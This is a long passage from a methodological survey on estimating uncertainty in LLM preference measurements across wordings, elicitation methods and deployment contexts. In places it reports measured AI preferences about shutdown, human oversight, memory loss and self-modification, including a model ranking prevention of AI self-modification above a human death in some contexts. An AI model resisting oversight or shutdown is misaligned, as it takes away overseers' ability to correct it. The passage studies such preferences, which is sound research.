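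The failure is clearest when the observed share is 0 or 1. If the model takes the money in 50 of 50 answers, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1, which would mean that a different answer was impossible. The Wilson interval, which contains the true shares that are reasonably compatible with the observed count, runs from 0.93 to 1. For 10 of 10 answers, it runs from 0.72 to 1. These intervals describe the model's answers to only one wording.

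Using few wordings causes a separate problem that collecting more answers does not solve. With three wordings, an interval that uses 1.96 contains the true average only about 81% of the time, even if the shares follow a bell curve. The correct multiplier is 4.30, which often makes the interval too wide to be useful.

Researchers can keep intervals between 0 and 1 by calculating them in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converting the endpoints back to shares. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. They are 0 for a 50% share, about 2.2 for 90%, and about 4.6 for 99%. In the invented data, the eight log-odds have a mean of 0.69 and, after correction for sampling noise, a standard deviation of 0.93. The resulting interval for the next wording is 0.16 to 0.95.

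The mean log-odds converts back to a share of 0.67, which describes a wording in the middle of the range. The average share is 0.64, so a report needs to make clear which figure it gives. The conversion to log-odds also fails for a wording with 50 out of 50 answers for the money, because its log-odds is infinite.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model avoids the infinite value by working from the counts. For the invented data, it could have these three parts:

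- The number of answers for the money under wording j follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and probability p_j.
- The log-odds of p_j equals α + u_j, where α is the level for a middling wording and u_j is the shift that wording j causes.
- The shifts u_j follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of τ.

A fitting program estimates α, τ and all eight shifts together. Each wording's estimate moves toward the others, and it moves further when the wording has fewer answers. Statisticians call this partial pooling. For the first wording, the estimate would be roughly 0.87 instead of the observed 0.90. If the 0.90 came from ten answers, the estimate would be roughly 0.80.

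*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical models of this kind. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because there are far more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two percentages. A preference study has the same imbalance if some wordings produce more unreadable replies than others. Averaging the wordings' shares, rather than pooling all the answers, also gives every wording equal weight.

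The software uses Bayesian statistics, so the researcher must specify in advance which values are plausible. Luettgau and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the assumptions are explicit and open to criticism. With few wordings, though, these assumptions can determine the result. In the example on coding and reasoning, one assumption is that the standard deviation within the domain level is probably not much above 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Applying that assumption to τ would cut the estimated spread in the invented data by more than half. Allowing values around 1 would be more suitable. A report should also show how the interval changes under another reasonable assumption.

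*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods and implements them in the HiBayES package. Its hierarchical estimates of how reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods in its software but acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies. For one preference and 20 or more wordings, the simple calculation is probably adequate unless many shares lie near 0 or 1. A hierarchical model is more useful when the numbers of answers are small or uneven.

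### Comparing two models

If two models answer the same wordings, the researcher should calculate the difference within each wording before averaging. Suppose a second model has shares of 0.88, 0.64, 0.74, 0.54, 0.52, 0.54, 0.22 and 0.24 under the eight wordings. Its average is 0.54, and its interval of 0.35 to 0.73 overlaps most of the first model's interval of 0.47 to 0.81.

The eight differences average 0.10 with a standard error of 0.027, so the confidence interval for the mean difference runs from 0.04 to 0.16. The first model probably chooses the money more often than the second. Wordings that favour the money tend to do so for both models, and subtraction removes this shared effect. Miller recommends the same paired comparison for test questions.

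Luettgau and colleagues instead suggest comparing the models' separate intervals. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive, so they would miss this difference. They also treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. That rule is unsafe for preferences, because a study with very few wordings gives a wide interval that may contain almost any other model's result. To claim that two models are equivalent, a researcher should decide beforehand the largest difference that would count as negligible, then check that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit.

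### Carrying wording variance into utilities and ranks

Utilities, ranks and exchange rates come from a fitting program, so there is no short formula for their standard errors. Researchers can use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated studies by drawing from the existing data. To include prompt variation, they have to draw whole wordings and not single answers:

1. Ask the same pairs of outcomes in every wording, in both orders, and record the wording of each answer.
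2. Draw k wordings at random from the k in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Combine all the answers from the drawn wordings, counting a wording twice if it appears twice, and refit the utilities.
4. Record the utilities, ranks and exchange rates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each figure.

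The procedure needs no further calls to the model. Drawing individual answers instead would keep every wording in nearly every round and so leave out the variation between wordings.

Every refit needs the same zero point and the same scale. In the formula from *Utility Engineering*, doubling all the means and all the noise standard deviations leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so without a fixed scale, utilities could differ between refits even when the predicted choices are the same. Mazeika and colleagues select new pairs according to earlier answers, so running their procedure separately for each wording would produce different sets of pairs. Selecting the pairs once, in a pilot, avoids this.

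For ranks, the researcher can report the middle 95% of an option's positions and the percentage of refits in which it ranks above a particular rival. This percentage measures how much the order depends on the choice of wordings, not the probability that the model "really" prefers the option.

Exchange rates can have very wide intervals because their formula contains an exponential. If two goods share a slope of 0.5, and b₁ − b₂ is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, the rate is 2.7 but its 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 8.8. Someone reporting only the rate could claim that the model values one good nearly three times as much as the other, although the data are compatible with equal value.

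Resampling doesn't make up for having too few wordings. For the average share in the invented data, it gives a standard error of 0.067, the same as Miller's uncorrected formula. When Qiu resampled whole templates in the ten-template design, which had only three or four templates at each of three difficulty levels, the intervals contained the target score 85% of the time instead of 95%. With 20 templates, they contained it 93% of the time.

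The units that the researcher resamples also determine what the interval describes. Huang resampled moral dilemmas and kept the question forms fixed, so those intervals describe how results might differ with other dilemmas, not with other question forms. Each estimate used at most 18 dilemmas, and Huang notes that the 1.35 million calls provided "stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom".

### Methods built for accuracy

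Lior et al., Luettgau et al. and Miller demonstrate their methods mainly on answers that are right or wrong. Their formulas also work for a single preference if 1 means "took the money" instead of "correct". Measuring preferences across many different pairs requires more changes, as *PromptEval* illustrates.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval to estimate a model's accuracy under each of 100 or more prompt templates without running every question in every template. The simplest version gives template i a value θ_i for how much it helps the model and question j a difficulty β_j. The probability of a correct answer is

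P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

The researcher spreads a limited number of calls evenly over templates and questions, fits these values, and uses them to predict the missing answers. The observed and predicted answers together give an accuracy for each template, and so a distribution over the whole pool. In tests on three benchmarks, 200 calls were often enough to estimate the middle of the distribution accurately. On BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, that was about 1% of the calls needed to run every template on every question. Estimating the extremes usually required more calls.

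PromptEval's results apply only to the given pool of templates, so a researcher who wants to generalise to new wordings still has to add the uncertainty from drawing that pool. The method's mathematical guarantee also assumes that its formula is correct, which is doubtful for preferences.

On a factual test, a clearer template can plausibly raise accuracy on most questions, so one value per template may describe its effect well. A preference study has no correct answers, so researchers must choose which option in each pair to code as 1, and that choice is arbitrary when the pairs have nothing in common. A wording might make the model favour cash over a car without affecting its choice between a car and a kayak. If a wording raises the share of the option coded as 1 in half the pairs and lowers it in the other half, the shifts can cancel in θ_i, and the fitted model would show almost no prompt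 variation even though the wording changed the shares in every pair.

One remedy is to analyze only pairs that share a common direction, such as a larger sum of money against a smaller one. Maia Polo and colleagues' test of a model acting as judge had a common direction because a higher score always meant a better verdict on the model being evaluated. They gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, 100 prompt templates, and the ranking of the four evaluated models changed in 36% of them. When pairs lack a common direction, the formula needs an extra term for each combination of wording and pair. Estimating these terms takes repeated answers to many combinations, which uses up much of the saving in calls.

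The spread also means something different for preferences than for accuracy. If a model answers 90% of factual questions correctly under one prompt and 60% under another, the higher figure is evidence of what it can do, and the lower one may reflect a poor prompt. If the model takes the money in 90% of answers under one wording and 34% under another, there is no correct answer to show which wording is better. The researcher can reject wordings that change the question, but the spread across the rest is part of the result.

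## Choosing between the average, quantiles and the worst case

The best summary of a spread of choice shares depends on what the reader wants to know. The average predicts how often users will get the money when they word the question in many different ways. A low quantile, such as the share that 95% of wordings reach or exceed, suits someone who needs the model to behave reliably for nearly every user. A guarantee that the share never falls below some level requires the worst case. The claim that a model prefers the money to the car requires sign stability, which is the fraction of prompts in the set on which the model prefers the same option.

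The table applies these summaries to the eight wordings from the previous section.

| Summary | Result for the money |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.64 |
| Median | 0.66 |
| 5% quantile | About 0.30 |
| Lowest and highest share | 0.34 and 0.90 |
| Sign stability | 6 of 8 wordings above one half |

Eight wordings are too few to show a 5% quantile directly, because each makes up 12.5% of the set. The figure of 0.30 assumes that the log-odds of the shares are normally distributed, and it could easily be wrong if they aren't.

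### How these summaries developed

Researchers developed most of these summaries for tests of ability. Mizrahi and colleagues argued that the purpose of an evaluation should determine how to combine scores from different instructions. A developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product should compare models by their maximum performance, meaning each model's score under its best instruction, and check the chosen instruction on new examples. A company presenting a new model should report the average. For platforms that offer many tasks, they proposed a combined score equal to the maximum multiplied by a "saturation" of 1 − (maximum − average).

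The choice of metric can change which model looks best. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B shared first place with a maximum of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores work out at about 0.32 and 0.30. None of these metrics uses the minimum.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argued for reporting the minimum as well. They took a set of everyday requests and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people checked and revised. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each response by estimating how likely it was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own response to the request. For every request, Cao and colleagues recorded the average, lowest and highest scores over the original and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each of these over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, averaged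 29.18%, with a worst score of 9.38% and a best score of 54.86%.

The worst score describes a user who happens to choose the least successful version of every request. The worst version can differ from one request to the next, so no single writing style necessarily produces this score. Part of the gap may also come from chance. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, defines its worst and best scores from one response per version, so a wording can score badly because of one unlucky response.

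Cao and colleagues also tried to identify the worst versions in advance and largely failed. Almost no version was the worst for all seven models they tested, and even among the three Llama models the overlap was only 2%. A researcher therefore can't find a model's worst wording by testing only the wordings that troubled another model. When Cao and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst versions of a request and asked which would get a better response from it, it chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

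Also in 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues proposed reporting quantiles, which their PromptEval method can estimate. They recommend the median for typical performance, the 95% quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile for what a user unfamiliar with prompt writing might get.

Studies that train models to be less sensitive to prompts now often report the average, best and worst scores across templates, as *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) does. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), training Llama 3.2 1B on many templates instead of one raised its average score from 0.58 to 0.70. The best score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the worst from 0.47 to 0.65, so most of the improvement came from the templates on which the model had done badly, which the average alone would not have shown.

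### Why a minimum needs a number of prompts

Cao and colleagues recalculated Llama-2-70B-chat's scores for every subset of the 11 versions. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all subsets of the same size.

| Versions per request | Worst score (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

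Every row uses the same model and responses. A developer who tested two versions would report a worst score of about 21%, while one who tested 11 versions of the same requests would report 9%. A minimum therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many prompts were tested. Cao and colleagues considered ten paraphrases sufficient because the scores were levelling off, but the last version still lowered the worst score from 9.93% to 9.38%. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of factual errors under paraphrase, includes the number in the name of its measure, "Worst-Case Error Rate@5".

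If a study draws wordings at random from a defined population, each wording has a 95% chance of missing the lowest 5% of that population. The chance that n wordings all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 66% for eight wordings and just under 5% for 59. A researcher therefore needs about 59 wordings for a 95% chance of including at least one from the lowest 5%. For the same chance of including one from the lowest 10%, the researcher needs 29 wordings, and for the lowest 1%, 299.

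The same calculation limits how much of the population could lie below the observed minimum. With 59 random wordings, the researcher can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the population would give a lower share than the lowest one found. With eight wordings, up to 31% could fall below the minimum of 0.34 at the same confidence level. Both limits assume enough answers per wording to make sampling variation negligible. Otherwise, the researcher should retest the wording with the lowest share and use only the new answers, as with the extreme formats described earlier.

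A study that tests random wordings cannot rule out a worse one that it missed, however many it tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest risk from any single query grows predictably with the number of queries, so a small test understates the worst case for a widely used model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewordings can change the probability of a rare harmful response by orders of magnitude. A guarantee based on testing can therefore cover a fixed list of prompts or a stated fraction of a population, but not every possible wording.

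### What counts as worst when no answer is correct

The worst prompt on a test of ability is the one that produces the fewest correct answers, but on a two-option preference question, the wording that gives one option its lowest share gives the other its highest. In the eight-wording data, the money's minimum share of 0.34 corresponds to the car's maximum of 0.66.

Metrics that treat a high score as good therefore don't work for preferences. The combined score of Mizrahi and colleagues would be 0.67 for the money and 0.46 for the car. These add up to more than 1, and neither measures how often the model chooses that option.

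The "worst" wording is the one least favourable to a particular claim. For the claim that the model prefers the money, it is the wording with a share of 0.34. For the claim that the model prefers the car, it is the wording with a share of 0.90, which is also the worst for the claim that the model has no preference because it is furthest from an even split.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model accepts human oversight, and each test question offers a choice between allowing a correction and avoiding it. The worst wording is the one under which the model allows the correction least often. The developer should set a threshold before seeing the results, such as allowing the correction in at least 90% of answers under every listed wording. Otherwise, a developer who sees that the model allowed it in 84% of answers under the worst wording might set the threshold at 80%.

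Sampling variation matters here too. If the model accepts the correction in 47 of 50 answers under the worst wording, the observed share of 94% is above the 90% threshold, but its Wilson interval runs from 84% to 98%. The true share could be below 90%, so the data don't establish the claim. With 50 answers, the lower end of the interval is above 90% only if the model accepts the correction in all 50.

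*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to decide whether small language models are good enough for particular tasks in larger automated systems. A model qualifies only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches a preset threshold. When the researchers repeated the tests with three neutral paraphrases, three results rose above the threshold, but the lower ends of their intervals stayed below it, so the verdicts didn't change.

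That rule requires strong evidence to claim that a model qualifies, but only weak evidence to claim that it falls short. An interval that includes the threshold supports neither claim. In the oversight example, the developer can say that acceptance reaches 90% only if the whole interval lies above 90%, and a critic can say that it falls short only if the whole interval lies below 90%.

### Sign stability and the claim that a model prefers A to B

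To calculate sign stability, the researcher averages each wording's share over the option orders, then counts the wordings on each side of one half. A share of exactly one half counts for neither side. In the eight-wording data, the money is ahead under six wordings and the car under two, so sign stability is 75%.

With so few wordings, this fraction is very uncertain. If the eight wordings are a random sample, the exact 95% interval for the fraction of all wordings that favour the money runs from about 35% to 97%. Even if all wordings were evenly divided, six or more in a sample of eight would favour the money 14% of the time. Fifteen of 20 wordings would give the same 75%, but with an interval from 51% to 91%, which just excludes an even division.

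Each wording's direction is also uncertain, because a share measured from 50 answers can fall on the wrong side of one half by chance. Judging by a Wilson interval for each wording, four clearly favour the money and one clearly favours the car. The intervals for the other three include one half. A report can publish these three counts, which are more informative than "6 of 8" alone.

Sign stability measures how consistent the direction of a preference is, not its strength. A model that takes the money in 51% of answers under every wording has a sign stability of 100%, although almost half its users would get the car. Reports should therefore give sign stability together with the average.

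*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) uses a related measure to study whether models keep or give up a position under pressure. It asks each question in three phrasings and checks whether all three give the same outcome. Agreement was only moderate for all four models, although their broad ranking was stable. A reader could rely on that ranking to see which model gives way most often, but a claim about one model's response to one question would need the results for each phrasing.

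When a study covers many pairs of options, it can also report the fraction of pairs for which the model prefers the same option under every wording. Like a minimum, this fraction can only stay the same or fall as the researcher adds wordings, so it too should be reported with the number of wordings.

### Three models with the same average

Models with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose three models each take the money in 64% of answers overall. The first takes it in 64% of answers under every wording. The second has the eight shares from the data, with each wording equally common. The third always takes the money under 64% of wordings and never under the rest.

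| | Steady model | Spread model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Median share | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Lowest share | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Wordings that favour the money | 100% | 75% | 64% |
| Chance that two answers match, same wording | 54% | 61% | 100% |
| Chance that two answers match, wordings drawn separately | 54% | 54% | 54% |

If each user picks a wording at random and asks once, each of the three models gives the money to 64% of users. Any two of those users get the same answer 54% of the time. The average is enough to predict the total across these users, and the differences between the models don't matter for that purpose.

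The difference between the steady model and the all-or-nothing model matters a great deal to a company that builds one wording into a product. With the steady model, 36% of its customers would get the car whichever wording it chose. With the all-or-nothing model, every customer would get the same thing, either the money or the car, and the company could decide which by changing the wording.

The claim that a model prefers the money fits the steady model best, though its preference is weak. For the spread model, the claim holds under most wordings. For the all-or-nothing model, it is misleading unless readers also know that about a third of wordings completely reverse the choice.

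Such models cannot be told apart in a study that runs each wording only once. Romanou and colleagues had this problem when they split the variation in models' test results into parts due to question difficulty and to prompt changes. Prompt changes made up as much as half of the total for some models, but because the researchers had run each version once, they treat that share as an upper limit on the effect of the prompts.

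Repeated answers separate the models well, though not perfectly. With 50 answers to each of eight wordings, the steady model's shares would typically range from about 0.54 to 0.74 by chance alone. In roughly one study in five, at least one wording would have a share of 0.5 or less, so sign stability would appear below 100%.

### Is the average a view the model holds?

One argument for treating the average as the model's view is that wordings add errors to an underlying preference, and averaging removes them. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* applies the same idea of an underlying preference to models that judge pairs of responses. It collects judgments under several rewordings and keeps the most consistent sets, on the assumption that these are probably closer to a "latent preference structure". This is reasonable when the shares cluster around one value,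 but discarding inconsistent judgments could remove evidence that no single preference exists.

A developer can also make a system behave as the average describes. Cao and colleagues had models generate each response from their word probabilities averaged over all 11 versions of a request. If the all-or-nothing model answered the money-or-car question this way, with a single letter and at temperature 1, it would take the money 64% of the time however a user worded the question.

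For Llama-2-70B-chat, this method gave a score of 31.36%, slightly above its ordinary average of 29.18%, but for the 13B version the score fell from 23.97% to 17.26%. When responses are longer than one letter, a system that combines wordings may therefore behave differently from the average of its separate responses. It also costs several times as much to run, and its behavior differs from that of a model that answers one prompt at a time.

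The main argument against the average is that it may not describe any answer the model tends to give. Someone who repeatedly asks the all-or-nothing model the same question will never see a share of 0.64. The average also depends on how often each wording occurs. In the eight-wording data, if half of users chose one of the two wordings that favour the car, the average share for the money would fall from 0.64 to 0.55 without any change in the model.

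Stable averages are weak evidence that individual answers are stable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions on facts and mathematics, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, yet on one test a model gave conflicting results on 47% of the questions, for example by answering one version correctly and another wrongly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the accuracy of Qwen 3 1.7B stayed at 16.9% when each question's most frequent result replaced the result for its original wording. The two results differed for 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

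The same could happen in a study of preferences. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often four models put a particular subject first in their decisions, using 262 prompts and one paraphrase of each. It found no reliable change in any model's average, and rightly concluded only that the results were robust to those paraphrases. Some individual decisions could still have reversed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

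The average is best understood as a prediction about a stated mix of wordings. It is reasonable to call it the model's view when the shares are close together and nearly all indicate the same preference. The eight-wording data don't meet that standard, and the all-or-nothing model is even further from it.

Before publishing an average, a researcher should check whether the results fall into separate groups of wordings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows such groups in tests of embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. One Qwen3 model's published score on a search test matched a second, higher peak in the distribution of scores across prompts, while most prompts gave lower scores. If the wordings that favour the car all contain the word "choose" and the others all contain "prefer", the two groups may differ in meaning, and a separate average for each would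 be more accurate than one for both. If the groups don't differ in this way, the report should give the size of each group and its typical share, because the overall average describes neither group.

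## Testing whether the result survives another elicitation method or deployment context

A model's answers can vary little across a prompt set but still change when a researcher asks about the same preference with a different kind of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang and colleagues found that rewording barely changed the value profiles, but that the values a model endorsed on a questionnaire only weakly matched those it acted on in scenarios. Testing only paraphrases would have missed this mismatch.

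The two answers can also contradict each other. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, had models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at the cost of an annual tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 answers of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 and the household earned $75,000. When asked instead for the highest tax the policy was worth, Haiku gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650, even though the household now earned $100,000. A bias toward "yes" may explain the votes, since the prompts always listed the two answers in the same order. Whatever the cause, the unanimous votes did not measure how much Haiku would advise the household to pay.

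The elicitation method is the kind of task that draws out a preference, such as a forced choice, a rating or a stated exchange rate. The deployment context is the task the model is doing when the choice arises, such as writing a news article. Changing either one tests whether the result holds under a different method or context, which paraphrasing the prompt cannot test.

### The same choice in different contexts

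Trhlik and colleagues compared five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video-blog script, and the question with no task. They named the task in a line above the options and told the model in a line below them to reason within it. The model could write a few hundred words of reasoning before it chose A or B. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices.

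In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's choices on each trait differed between each pair of contexts, which made 60 tests per model. On Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of the 60 differences (37%) were significant. Paraphrasing the question produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). With a significance threshold of 5%, about 5% of tests would be positive by chance alone, so there is no sign that temperature mattered.

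Across all five models, context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, from 15 of 60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 tests, or 10%. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because 3 positives in 30 tests are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 3% to 26%, even if the tests are independent. Trhlik and colleagues ran the paraphrase check only on Llama 3.3 70B, so it doesn't show how the other four models respond to rewording. Both percentages count how often a test detected a change, not how large the change was.

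Every model ranked Global South countries higher in the video script, and Global North countries higher with the bare question, than it did on average across the contexts. The audit behind the University of Oxford's announcement that ChatGPT favours wealthier, Western regions used bare questions, so it may have measured the model near the end of its range that most favours the North.

The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities separately for each context. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The correlation can be high despite these changes because the list includes nuclear war and small gifts of money, whose order hardly ever changes.

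However, each outcome has ten chances to count toward the 60.8%, because five contexts make ten pairs. When each pair is counted separately, 21.9% of comparisons were significant, and the average outcome moved 2.5 places out of 50. These figures better describe what happens when one context replaces another. Some of the changes still matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

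### Why ratios between utilities are fragile

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest exchange rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median of these factors was 2.47 when averaged over the models, and ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Such ratios depend on where the researcher sets zero. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 in both contexts, while outcome B has 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. The ratio of A to B doubles from 5 to 10. Adding 1 to every utility changes none of the predicted choices, but the ratio then rises from 3/1.4 to 3/1.2, a factor of only 1.17. This study sets zero at "no change", which is sensible, but another reference point would have given a different factor.

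Sampling noise also raises the factor, as it does in any comparison of extremes. Comparing two contexts at a time gives a typical factor of 1.55. The changes in rank are stronger evidence than the exchange rates, because ranks don't depend on the choice of zero.

### Whether a new context is a new question

A person with settled views might choose differently in a Reddit post than in a school essay because the readers differ, so a model that does the same has not necessarily contradicted itself. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a context changes the model's preference or only its guess about what the user wants.

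The reason a result differs between contexts matters little to a company that uses the model to write news articles, because its readers get whatever the model chooses in that context. The reason does matter for a claim about what the model prefers in general. A report should therefore give separate results for each context rather than average them as if the contexts were paraphrases.

### Five methods on the same outcomes

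Studies that use different methods usually also differ in their models and options, so readers can't tell why their results disagree. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, changed only the method. The study covers 15 outcomes that concern the model itself, such as shutdown, human oversight and losing its memory between conversations. Eight models answered questions about every outcome five times under each of these methods:

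- a forced choice between two outcomes, with the prompt from *Utility Engineering*
- a ramp in which the model collects points at a rising cost, described in numbers, until it stops
- the same kind of ramp with the cost described in words
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another
- a prediction of the model's own forthcoming choice

Hung then split the variance in the scores into parts. Two parts cover model-specific variance, which comes from differences in how models order the outcomes. The part that is consistent across methods is 0.0279, and the part that changes with the method is 0.1963. So 87.6% of the model-specific variance depends on the method (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)).

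Noise alone could make this share positive, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the method had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

The correlations between methods, averaged over all eight models, suggest that only similar methods produce similar orderings. The forced choice and the self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps at 0.86. But the forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal one.

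### The generalisability coefficient

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that a fresh draw of measurement conditions would reproduce, from 0 to 1. Hung applies it to the differences between models' profiles. With k methods and r repeats of each,

G = V_s / (V_s + V_m/k + V_r/(kr))

V_s is the stable variance (0.0279), V_m is the method-dependent variance (0.1963), and V_r is the variance between repeats (0.3279). The last two terms have the same form as the variance of an average over wordings, with methods in place of wordings.

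The formula gives 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348 for five methods and five repeats, and 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051 for one method and one repeat. The table shows Hung's results for other designs.

| Methods | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

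With five methods and five repeats of each, doubling the methods would improve the coefficient far more than doubling the repeats. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for measurements that support decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods with five repeats each.

Hung uses a coefficient of 0.051 to describe published studies that rely on one method. This is too low for a study with many repeats, because the last term of the formula shrinks as the number of repeats, r, grows. But more repeats cannot raise the coefficient for a single method above 0.124, its value without that term.

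### What the 87.6% can support

The study is a preprint from a research sprint, and Hung collected the main data in 102 minutes. The calculation requires a complete set of scores, which Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not give, leaving five of the eight models. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions that required a score and gave usable answers to 63.3%. The results therefore don't cover Claude, although its developer, Anthropic, has promised to ask models about their preferences before retiring them.

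Because the five methods use different units, Hung rescaled each model's scores within each method to a common average and spread. This removes any information about whether one model accepts the outcomes more readily overall than another. It can also magnify trivial differences. Gemini, one of the five models kept, answered exactly zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, so its rescaled profile for that method depends on the few nonzero answers. But the main result doesn't depend on that method alone, since the share stayed between 81.3% and 93.4% whichever method Hung left out.

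Hung also warns that some of the verbal ramp's scores may be reversed, because the source had no wording for favourable outcomes and Hung had to write it. A complete reversal seems unlikely, because correcting it would change the ramp's correlation with its numerical counterpart from 0.86 to −0.86, which would be strange for two such similar tasks. The scores for favourable outcomes alone could still be reversed, which would weaken the evidence that the verbal ramp and the forced choice give results in opposite directions.

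Each method also had only one wording. Some of the variance that Hung attributes to the method might also appear between two wordings of the same method, so 87.6% is better read as the combined effect of method and wording. The projection of 38 methods is also uncertain, because it treats the five methods as a random sample from a larger population, although two of them are nearly identical and two others are closely related.

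The coefficient measures only how well a study can tell models apart. Preferences that all five models share don't count toward V_s, and the models had similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. For a claim about how one model orders the outcomes, without comparing it with others, the shared preferences should count too. Including them, along with the disagreement between methods that all the models share, raises the coefficient to about 0.65 for five methods with five repeats and 0.21 for one method with one repeat. A single method is still weak evidence for such a claim, but stronger than 0.051 suggests.

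The coefficient also differed greatly between outcomes. It was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.77 for criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model, but zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, loss of memory and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero means only that Hung found no difference between the models that held across methods, not that the models are indifferent to the outcome.

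### Ratings, choices and spontaneous answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared elicitation methods on a much larger set of 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy. It tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options.

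Ratings predicted choices fairly well. Across the 17 configurations with enough usable data, the higher-rated response won a median of about 73% of comparisons, counting tied ratings as half. Guessing would give 50%. Ten configurations met all the criteria Chetvergov and colleagues had set in advance for coverage, significance and consistency across the four collections of situations.

The methods agreed less on which values mattered most to a model. Chetvergov and colleagues converted the responses to profiles of ten values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and spontaneous answers, and 0.43 between ratings and spontaneous answers.

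The two lower figures depend partly on how a program finds values in free text. One scoring program found no value in nearly half of the answers, while another found several in almost every answer. No configuration met the coverage requirement for these comparisons, so Chetvergov and colleagues treat the correlations as exploratory.

In one situation, GLM-4.7's preferred response depended on the elicitation method, which an average over methods would hide. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it chose between pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control.

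### What happens when models may decline to choose

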